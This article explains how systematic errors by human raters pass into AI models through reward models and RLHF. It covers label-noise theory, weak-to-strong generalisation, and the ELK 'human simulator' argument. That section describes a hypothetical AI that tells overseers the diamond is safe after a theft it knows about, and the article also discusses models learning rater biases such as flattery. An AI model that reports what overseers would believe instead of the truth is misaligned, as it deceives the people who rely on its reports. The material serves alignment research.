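# Systematic errors of human raters and which of them AI models can learn

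## How human ratings train AI models, and what counts as a rating error

Developers train and test AI models using the judgements of raters, people who label, score or compare outputs. Some rating errors are random slips that nothing about the item predicts, and these largely cancel out when a developer collects many labels. Others are systematic, meaning they recur in the same direction on items of the same kind, as when a rater consistently overrates long answers. A capable model trained on the labels may learn to reproduce a systematic error. Whether it does depends first of all on how the ratings are used in training.

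### From a rating to a trained model

The usual method for training AI models on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and textbooks still teach its version of the method.

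A model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue, and a rater picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and saved time by asking them to rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They used labels on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to prompts. The language model then answered a set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much from its original version.

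Raters took no part in that last stage. Any errors they made reach the finished model through the reward model, which scores answers that no rater has seen.

Developers now use human labels alongside other sources of feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the rater with an automatic check of the answer. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories nevertheless still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

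### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

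Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. If raters chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or about 1.

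This calculation does not depend on why the raters chose A. The fitted gap is 1 whether they found it clearer or were impressed by its length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of an answer the raters respond to, and warns against reading it as an absolute measure of quality.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Even when the gap in reward is enormous, the rater is therefore predicted to pick the better clip only 95% of the time. These random answers are equally likely to favour either clip, whatever the clips show, so the assumption doesn't account for a rater who reliably picks the worse clip when the clips are of a certain kind.

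### Error, taste and values

A rating error is a departure from a standard that someone could in principle know. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly assumes that outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even when nobody can discern it immediately. Lambert contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. People can argue about the poems indefinitely, but the question about the president has a right answer, which a rater can miss.

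The words "in principle" matter because many judgements can't be checked against a known answer when the rater makes them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to the history of science, in which whole fields rejected well-supported ideas until later work corrected the mistake. Those scientists were wrong at the time, even though nobody could yet have checked their judgements.

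What counts as a rating error also depends on what the developer asked for. Raters compare answers, so a rater who picks the less wrong of two wrong answers has made no error. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Favouring a helpful but risky answer could therefore have been correct during training but an error in the evaluations. Their raters also had to guess what the user wanted, because someone else had usually written the prompt, and they could guess wrong.

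If a rater who likes brevity is given two accurate answers and asked which she would rather receive, she can pick the shorter one without being wrong, because the question is about her own preference. But if the instructions ask which answer would serve a patient better, and the longer answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction that the shorter one omits, picking the shorter one is an error, even though her taste has not changed and her label looks the same in the data. Raters can also supply misleading data without making any mistakes. If most users want fuller answers and the developer wants to please most users, the developer is at fault for choosing raters who prefer brevity.

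A rater who approves code that does not run is easier to classify. AISI gives the example of a judge who may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will execute. Running the program settles the question. If it fails, the rater's label is wrong, even if she was sincere and careful and a hundred colleagues agreed with her. Calling the label an error does not mean she was at fault. If she was asked which program is easier to read, however, a crash does not make her answer wrong.

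Most datasets mix errors with legitimate disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that partly separates them. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, giving a written reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it still considered their own reason valid. In one pair, the first sentence reported that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and the second stated that they can cost as much as $5. One rater had labeled this an implication and another a contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons, so only "neither" remained.

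Of the 500 items, 188 (37.6%) contained at least one such error. Agreement among the raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the labels that the raters who gave them had later rejected. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other raters accepted. Yet much of the disagreement remained after the self-check, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. The error rate can't be assumed to hold for other data, because the researchers drew their items from a collection already known for disagreement. The method also catches only errors that a rater can recognise on a second look, so it would probably miss the error of the rater who approved the broken code.

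Error is hardest to distinguish from disagreement when raters judge questions of value. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues separate the two in *AI alignment is a human problem*, listing "plural and contested values" and biased judgement as different bottlenecks in human supervision. AISI, however, includes "moral blind spots" among the causes of systematic error. A moral blind spot is an error only if the rater misses a moral fact or a verdict that she would reach on reflection, and philosophers disagree about whether either exists. Studies that measure error can avoid this dispute by using questions with reference answers, but that excludes most ethical judgements.

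### The parts of a label

Suppose that four raters score the same answer from 1 to 10, and that its true quality is 5. Each score is then a sum:

score = truth + shared bias + rater's habit + item difficulty + chance

The shared bias is a lean that all the raters have in common, for instance towards confident prose. A habit belongs to one rater, who may be lenient or strict. Item difficulty stands for whatever misleads people about this particular answer, such as a flaw buried in the middle of it. Chance covers the misread line and the slip of the hand. In this invented example the habits and the chance errors happen to cancel exactly:

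| Rater | Truth | Shared bias | Habit | Item difficulty | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

The average is 6.5, which is 1.5 points too high. With real raters, chance errors don't cancel exactly, but their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If chance typically moves one label by 2 points, it moves the average of 100 labels by 0.2 points and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. The shared bias stays at 1 point however many labels are collected, so a developer who pays for 10,000 labels gets a precise estimate of the wrong score, 6.5.

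Raters' habits cancel out only if they bias ratings in different directions, so they do not cancel out if one person labels everything. Adding raters does not reduce the effect of an item's difficulty on its ratings, although these effects may offset one another over many items.

The same holds for preference labels. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but A is longer, and 60% of raters choose it because raters tend to prefer longer answers. The gap between their Bradley-Terry scores should be 0, but it comes out at ln(60/40), about 0.41, whether the developer collects a thousand labels or a million. Whether the reward model also favours long answers elsewhere depends on whether the error is learnable, meaning that a model can predict it on new items from its training data.

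In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say that averaging ratings is enough when raters understand the question in the same way, they hold stable views (which some do not), and the rating task captures those views without distortion. Disagreement is then mostly random error. They think that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions. But a consistent rater can still measure the wrong thing. If she takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", she will give the same answer every time, and a consistency test will not detect the error.

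Lambert offers a more reassuring rule of thumb, that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while data from AI models is the reverse. If that is right, most errors in human labels will average out. But the rule only compares the two sources and doesn't measure the bias of either. Lambert also warns, in a chapter on preference data, that biases towards verbosity and flattery can easily pass to the final model.

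Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. The small gap suggests that little of what the models learned was specific to individual raters. The experiment cannot show how much of the rest was accurate judgment and how much was bias the raters shared.

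### Agreement and accuracy

Developers seldom know the correct labels, so they often report how much raters agree with one another. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. In the same study, the raters who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Two people who toss coins over a pair of answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

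kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, observed agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. Correcting for chance lowers the score more when one label is rare. If two raters each flag 5% of answers as harmful, they would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance, nearly always because neither flagged the answer. Actual agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of only 0.16.

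Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it doesn't measure whether the raters are right. For example, suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of programs by reading them, and both always choose the tidier program. They agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1. If the tidier program crashes in 40 of the pairs while the other runs, both raters are wrong about those 40 pairs.

Disagreement is more informative. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that where only one label can be correct, a split between raters can indicate an error, since at least one of them must be wrong. If every comparison in the OpenAI data had a single right answer, raters who disagreed on 27.4% of them could have been right at most 86.3% of the time on average. Their accuracy could have been as low as 13.7% if they were wrong whenever they agreed. Such low accuracy is implausible, but the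 agreement rate alone does not rule it out.

Only a comparison with reference answers can narrow that range. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions on topics such as factual accuracy, deception by AI models and unsafe actions by AI agents. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that AI models also found hard, so raters probably do better in ordinary work. Still, this is a poor result for majority voting, which many developers use to clean their labels.

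### Systematic human error as a research problem

AISI lists "Systematic human error" as an open problem in its research agenda. The causes it names include moral blind spots, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning. It asks how developers could design the rating process so that fewer of these errors get into the training signal. Its suggestions include pooling the judgements of several raters, giving more weight to confident judgements, and letting raters talk before they decide. Pooling reduces errors that come from chance or from individual habits. Weighting by confidence could reduce errors that pooling misses, but only if raters tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so it won't remove a bias that raters mistake for knowledge.

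AISI also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, and that any AI assistants helping the raters are weaker than the model. This makes the problem pressing, because a developer in that position cannot check the labels by giving a sample to a better judge when the best judge available may be the model in training.

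## What makes a rating error learnable

A learnable error is one that a model can predict on new items. Suppose a rater compares two medical answers, a short one that is right and a long one that is wrong, and picks the long one. Let x be everything the model sees, here the question and the two answers, let y* be the right label, and let y be the rater's label. An error is learnable to the extent that it shifts P(y | x), the probability of each label given x, away from y* on new items, in a way the model can pick up from its training data. If raters choose the right answer 90% of the time when both answers are equally long, but only 30% of the time when the wrong one is much longer, then the extra length raises the probability of the wrong label from 0.1 to 0.7 on every such pair.

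### Why training reproduces the error

If raters choose the long answer with probability p, and the model predicts that they will do so with probability q, the average penalty per label is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. The best prediction is therefore the raters' actual rate, errors included. With p = 0.7, a model that predicts 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.61. A model that ignores length and predicts 0.1 gets 1.64, so training leads it to take the raters' bias into account.

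*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) notes that squared error has the same property, but that the argument assumes a model that can represent any function. In the paper's counterexample, items are spread along a line, half with label 0 spaced evenly between −3 and 1, and half with label 1 spaced evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 therefore rises in steps from 0 to 1/2 to 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve, so it misses the steps however much data it gets.

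Reward models are also limited by giving each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This ranking can contradict the raters on a particular pair. Suppose answer A corrects a popular myth, B avoids the subject and C repeats the myth. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 55% of the time, because many of them believe the myth. A's average chance is 57.5% and B's is 65%, so the reward model ranks B above A, although most raters prefer A. The raters' error about C has changed how the model ranks A and B.

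### When the wrong label wins

A model that has to name one answer does best to name the likelier one. If 40% of raters are wrong about a pair, it still picks the right answer, but if 60% are wrong, it picks the wrong one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a general version of this. Let η be the true probability that an answer is harmful, and let f be the chance that a rater flips the label, in either direction. The probability that the rater's label is "harmful" is then

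f + (1 − 2f)η

If f is below 1/2 on every item, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when η is. The best yes-or-no classifier is therefore the same for clean and flawed labels, even if raters make far more errors on some items than on others. This result also requires a model that can represent any function. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's earlier proof that common training methods can leave a linear classifier no better than random guessing, even when the errors are purely random.

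The guarantee also covers only the 50% cut-off. Suppose a developer wants to block answers with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, and raters flip 20% of labels. A perfectly harmless answer then gets a predicted 20% chance of being harmful, so the filter blocks it. The correct cut-off would be 26%, but the developer can't calculate it without knowing how often raters err.

RLHF is sensitive in the same way, because the language model trains on the scores themselves, not just on which answer scores higher. If raters choose the right answer 90% of the time, it scores ln(90/10), or about 2.2, higher than the other. If a bias cuts that to 60%, the gap shrinks to 0.4. The right answer still scores higher, but a wrong answer now needs only a small advantage in something else to outscore it. Errors on close calls are less damaging. Menon and colleagues showed that if the chance of a flipped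 label depends only on how close the call is, and is highest for the closest calls, the flawed labels still rank items in the correct order.

Developers can't tell from labels alone whether raters are making a systematic error. A preference for longer answers, for example, looks the same in the data whether or not it is justified. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when the error rate can depend on both the item and its true label, reliable learning requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions. One such assumption is that raters are right more often than not on every item, but a bias towards length can break it.

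### Three conditions

A model can learn a rating error only if the cause is detectable from its input, the cause shifts labels in a consistent direction, and the resulting pattern is easy to fit compared with the truth, given the data. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

When the training data don't record the cause of a rating error, the model learns only the error's average effect. Suppose that raters approve every answer on Friday afternoons. This error is simple and always in the same direction, but if the data don't include the day, the model can't learn to approve everything on Friday afternoons. If a fifth of the labels come from those afternoons and the raters are otherwise accurate, it learns that every wrong answer has a 20% chance of approval. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a cause hidden context, and their examples include the date, the rater's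 identity and passing irrationality.

That average can still do harm. If 60% of the labels came from Friday afternoons, the model would approve wrong answers all week. A hidden cause can also correlate with something the model can see. If raters always do the medical questions on Fridays, for example, the model can learn to approve medical answers.

Suppose some answers contain a table with misaligned columns, and raters who try to read it end up guessing. The model can detect the misalignment, and the pattern is simple, but the guesses favour neither answer. The model therefore learns to predict a 50–50 split on these pairs and doesn't learn to prefer the wrong answer. It would learn that preference if the misalignment always made the wrong answer look right.

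Suppose that raters label multiplication problems using an answer key in which 5% of the entries are misprints. All the raters make the same mistakes, and each mistake depends only on the question, which the model can see. But the misprints follow no rule. A model that learns to multiply can predict 95% of the labels, but the misprints in its training data don't help it predict the others. It could learn them all only if its training data covered every question in the key. Whether a model can learn an error therefore depends on the model and the amount of training data as well as on the raters.

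Whether a model learns a rater's errors also depends on how long training lasts. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small neural network (the student) trained on labels from a simpler linear model (the supervisor). Each artificial item contained two signals of its class and some irrelevant noise, much as a photo of a dog might show a face, a tail and some grass. Some signals were easy to learn and others hard. The supervisor could use the easy signals but did no better than chance on items that had only hard ones. Because the supervisor labelled items by a fixed formula, the student could in principle have copied every mistake.

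With plenty of data, the student instead got almost everything right early in training, while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. It could learn the hard signals from items that also contained easy ones. But when the researchers kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rate rose almost to the supervisor's. With scarce data, a student that fitted all the wrong labels could still do well on new items, provided it had enough examples.

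### Memorising, knowing and amplifying

A model can also reproduce a wrong label by memorising that one item. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures this by comparing training with and without the item:

mem(i) = P(model gives xᵢ the label yᵢ, trained on all items) − P(model gives xᵢ the label yᵢ, trained on all items except i)

Suppose a rater labels a photo of a deer "horse", and models trained on that photo repeat the label 95% of the time. If models trained without the photo call it a horse 5% of the time, the score is 0.90 and the label is memorised. If they call it a horse 85% of the time, the score is 0.10, because models learn the error from other photos. The second probability in the formula, which is how often models trained without the photo repeat the error, therefore directly measures learnability.

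Feldman argues that accurate models often have to memorise. If a dataset contains only one photo of a rare kind of bird, a model can't infer its label from the other photos, so memorising the given label is usually its best option, even though some such labels are wrong. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports this with evidence that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also unusual images that help them classify similar ones in the test set. If a common kind of item is mislabelled once, the model can infer the right label from the other examples. A memorised error can still affect a few other items, since a model that memorises the wrong label for one rare bird will probably give the same label to others of its kind.

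In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) applied Feldman's formula to real mistakes. They used 50,000 small images that 747 crowd workers had sorted into ten classes, with about 17–18% of the labels wrong. For comparison, they made artificial errors that mixed up the same classes at the same rates, but on randomly chosen images. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving out a different random part of the labels under study each time.

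The networks learned more of the human errors than of the artificial ones. An error counted as learned if networks gave the wrong label more than 60% of the time, both when they had trained on the image and when they had not. The learned human errors came in clusters of similar images, such as deer that workers had called horses. A few of the "deer" may have been moose, in which case their reference labels were also wrong. The memorisation score alone would not have shown that more human errors were learned, because more of the artificial errors had low scores. Those scores were often low because the networks failed to reproduce the wrong label even after training on it.

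A language model trained on text about human biases may correctly predict that raters will choose the longer answer, and still choose the shorter one when asked which is right. Whether it acts on the bias depends on what training rewards. A reward model scores better in training when it uses all its information about the raters' errors, and RLHF then passes the bias on to the language model.

Amplification means that the model's error is larger than the raters'. If 60% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, a model that predicts 0.6 has learned their bias at its true size, while a model that always chooses the longer answer has amplified it.

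### Which errors a linear student inherits

"Easy to fit" has a precise meaning in a simple theory. Suppose that a student model scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features, and that training minimises the squared difference between its scores and the supervisor's labels. The scores for all possible items can be treated as one point in a space with many dimensions. The points that the student can reach form a flat surface, called a subspace, and training picks the point on it closest to the labels, which is called the projection of the labels onto the subspace.

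The supervisor's error splits into a part that lies inside the student's subspace and a part at right angles to it. The student copies the inside part and loses the outside part. It also misses any part of the truth that its features can't express, and the average squared size of that part is a floor that even perfect labels would not lower. Because the parts are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives their combined size:

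student's risk = floor + (error inside)²

supervisor's risk = (error inside)² + (error outside)²

Risk here means average squared error. The student beats its supervisor when the squared error outside is larger than the floor.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use these identities to show that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. In their example, the supervisors are equally accurate on average in two imagined worlds, and only the direction of their errors differs:

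| Average squared size | Mostly filtered out | Mostly copied |
|---|---|---|
| Error inside the student's subspace | 1 | 4 |
| Error outside it | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisors' risk | 5 | 5 |
| Floor | 2 | 2 |
| Student's risk | 3 | 6 |

The student does better than its supervisors in one world and worse in the other. If length is one of the student's features, an error proportional to length lies entirely inside its subspace, and the student inherits all of it. A supervisor whose squared error is 1, all inside the subspace, is therefore a worse teacher than one whose squared error is 9, all outside it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a related formula, where the student's risk grows with the number of dimensions of misleading group features it learns from its teacher.

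Li and Cai also prove that the errors a student will inherit can't be identified from unlabelled data alone, even an unlimited amount. They construct two possible truths under which the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the risk by 1 under one truth and lowers it by 3 under the other. As in Im and Grigas's result, some correct labels are needed to tell the two truths apart.

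Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had earlier used the same geometry to estimate how much a student improves. They assume that the student is able to represent the truth, so that the floor is zero. The average squared difference between the trained student's scores and its training labels, which they call the misfit, then consists entirely of error that the student has dropped. This gives

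student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit

If the supervisor's risk is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's risk is at most 1. The result holds for any convex set of functions, including subspaces. A set is convex if every weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.

In their simulations, the improvement was almost exactly equal to the misfit. On real data, the formula was less accurate. When they predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, choosing the supervisor with the lowest risk minus misfit gave the best student, but that student's risk was 1.07, above the formula's upper limit of 0.90. In a test on another molecular dataset, the same rule led to a student with a risk of 5.0, while the best student had a risk of 3.8.

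The assumption that the student can represent the truth is crucial. When Charikar and colleagues had the stronger model supervise the weaker one instead, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. A developer therefore can't count a student's disagreement with its raters as progress without an independent reason to think that the student can represent the truth.

### Limits of the linear theory

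The theory treats a supervisor's labels as a fixed function of the input x, so it leaves out tiredness and other hidden causes. It also assumes that training is a true projection. Li and Cai give an example in which the right score is 1 and the training method halves every label, as methods that deliberately shrink scores can do. A student trained on the correct label of 1 answers 0.5, while one trained on a wrong label of 2 answers 1, which is correct. The supervisor's error cancels the training method's bias, which can't happen with a projection.

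Reward models are trained to predict choices, so they use cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty used above, instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to cross-entropy, but its version measures the mismatch between student and labels in the opposite direction from ordinary training. It also needs a convex set of models, or an average of many output layers that approximates one. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that in classification it may matter whether a supervisor's errors are random or correlated. Their theory can't distinguish the two, because it guarantees that any disagreement with the supervisor moves the student towards the truth.

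Theorists have since studied models closer to real networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) examines two-layer networks in which the student is wider than its teacher. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

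These networks still have fixed features, whereas fine-tuning can change a language model's features. An error that starts outside the student's subspace may then end up inside it, as with the student model in Oh and colleagues' study, which first corrected its supervisor's mistakes and later copied them. Li and Cai's experiments all used synthetic data and don't show how often accuracy and teaching value diverge in practice.

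## Experiments on which errors models copy

The linear theory predicts which errors a student inherits only if the student's features are fixed and known, and a large language model's features are rarely either. Researchers have therefore trained models on flawed labels and checked which mistakes the models repeat on new items. Much of this work is relevant to the argument that training on human labels tends to produce a model that predicts what people would say is right instead of what is right.

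### The human-simulator argument

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show if it takes a given series of actions. Its developers also want it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on the answers people give after seeing the footage and the actions. People will answer wrongly if a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way they can't follow. But the system must take the tampering into account to predict the doctored footage, so it must hold that information in some form.

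Training could lead the system to answer in either of two ways. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms, and would report the theft. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and would report that the diamond is safe. The argument that training favours the human simulator runs as follows:

1. Human errors are systematic.
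2. A capable model can predict them.
3. When the labels contain predictable errors, predicting the rater earns a lower training penalty than being right.
4. Training therefore favours a model that simulates the rater.

The claim about penalties follows from the training formula, which gives the lowest penalty to a model that predicts the raters' actual choices, including their errors. The conclusion is less certain, because real training usually stops before the model fits its labels perfectly, and a model that has already learned a lot may learn the truth more easily than the errors.

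Perfect labels wouldn't rule out a human simulator either. A human simulator and a direct translator would then fit the training data equally well, and the outcome would depend on which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a simulated world made of grid cells that live or die by simple rules. They imagine inhabitants who can't see single cells and instead think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, whereas a human simulator only needs the inhabitants' rules of thumb about how objects behave. If the patterns are large enough, the simulator is simpler.

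One proposed remedy is to reward a model for giving answers that are hard to predict. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a human simulator varies its answers by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible. Such counterexamples are deliberate worst cases. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

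### Do human errors depend on the item?

The first premise would fail if people's mistakes were random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they are, on the 50,000 small images that Lim and colleagues later used in their study of memorisation. Three crowd workers labelled each image, and taking a majority vote cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%.

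The researchers divided the images of each class into five groups of similar-looking images and counted how often workers gave each wrong label in each group. They did the same for matching artificial errors on randomly chosen images. The human errors differed from group to group by far more than chance would produce. For instance, workers gave some kinds of deer different wrong labels from others. Workers also leaned towards "horse" over "deer" and "automobile" over "truck".

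Human errors reduced a standard network's accuracy about four times as much as artificial errors did. When trained on correct labels, the network classified 92.9% of new images correctly. With artificial errors in about 17% of the labels, its accuracy was 91.0%, and with the same number of human errors it was 85.0%.

The difference was much smaller when Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 classes. Standard training lost only 1.2 points more with human errors than with artificial ones, and five of the eleven training methods did slightly better with human errors. Some of the labels counted as errors in that dataset were defensible. For example, one worker labeled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man", but the reference label was "flatfish".

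The training method mattered even with ten classes. DivideMix first picks out labels that look clean, then learns from the remaining images without relying on their labels. It reached 95.2% accuracy with the human labels, compared with 95.4% with correct ones. The errors in this dataset were systematic enough to mislead a standard network, but not every method.

### Which human errors do networks learn as patterns?

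A fall in accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a network has learned. Memorisation scores are more informative, but they initially misled Lim and colleagues, who had expected the human errors to score lower than the artificial ones and found the reverse.

A low score can mean that networks learned an error from similar images, but also that they never learned it at all. These invented cases show the difference:

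| What happened to the wrong label | Repeated after training on the image | Repeated without training on it | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from similar images | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Memorised | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Never learned | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Many artificial errors fell in the bottom row, while the top row held more human errors than artificial ones. The researchers judged this from the density of points on a plot of the two probabilities and reported no counts, so the study doesn't establish what share of human errors networks learn as patterns.

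This finding is compatible with an earlier study by Wei and colleagues, although they reported that networks memorise human errors more readily than artificial ones. They counted a training image as memorised whenever the network gave any class a probability above 95%, so their count would also include images whose wrong labels the network had learned from similar images.

Lim and colleagues then imitated the human pattern. They chose random spots within each class and gave every image near a spot the same wrong label. For comparison, they used an existing method that puts errors on images close to the boundary between two classes. With 35% of labels wrong in both cases, standard training reached 84.4% accuracy with boundary errors and 75.4% with clustered ones. With 100 classes, the figures were 63.4% and 46.2%. The model's accuracy therefore depended on where the errors fell.

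### Strong students with weak supervisors

These image networks had little prior knowledge to counteract a wrong label, but a large language model may know the right answer before training on the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise a superhuman model. No such model existed, so they had small language models supervise large ones.

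They trained a small model on correct labels and then had it label new items, mistakes included. A larger model, the student, trained on those labels. To find the student's ceiling, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

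The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students usually did better than their supervisors, and the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On the preference labels that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the PGR was about 0.1.

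The preference result is the most relevant to RLHF, but its "correct" labels were the choices of human raters. A PGR of 1 would therefore have meant that the student predicted those choices, including the biased ones, as well as a model trained directly on them. The experiment measured whether students copied the small model's errors, and it provides no evidence about the raters' own errors.

Students copied some of those errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training item once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on the preference task and 0.15 on the language tasks. But the researchers needed correct labels to find the peak, so a developer without them couldn't use this method.

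Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must make the same mistake on at least 10%. Some shared mistakes may not be copied, since AI models tend to err on the same items anyway.

An extra training term reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less, or hurt performance, when the student and supervisor were close in size.

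### Equally accurate labels with different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed its errors. The simplest version used science questions and a list of numerical features that a language model computed for each question. The supervisor was a logistic regression that received only the first part of the list. The student received the whole list, so it could reproduce everything the supervisor did.

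When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student did little better than the supervisor and reproduced many of its errors. The researchers then used correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

A third version combined the two: the supervisor used 300 features, and the researchers randomly flipped some of its labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. The student had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the invented rating example with four raters would suggest.

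The researchers also fine-tuned whole language models on sets of labels with different kinds of error. Some sets had random flips, and others had a weak model's real mistakes. In the rest, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or the items that model most confidently got right. The PGR varied widely, even though every set was equally accurate.

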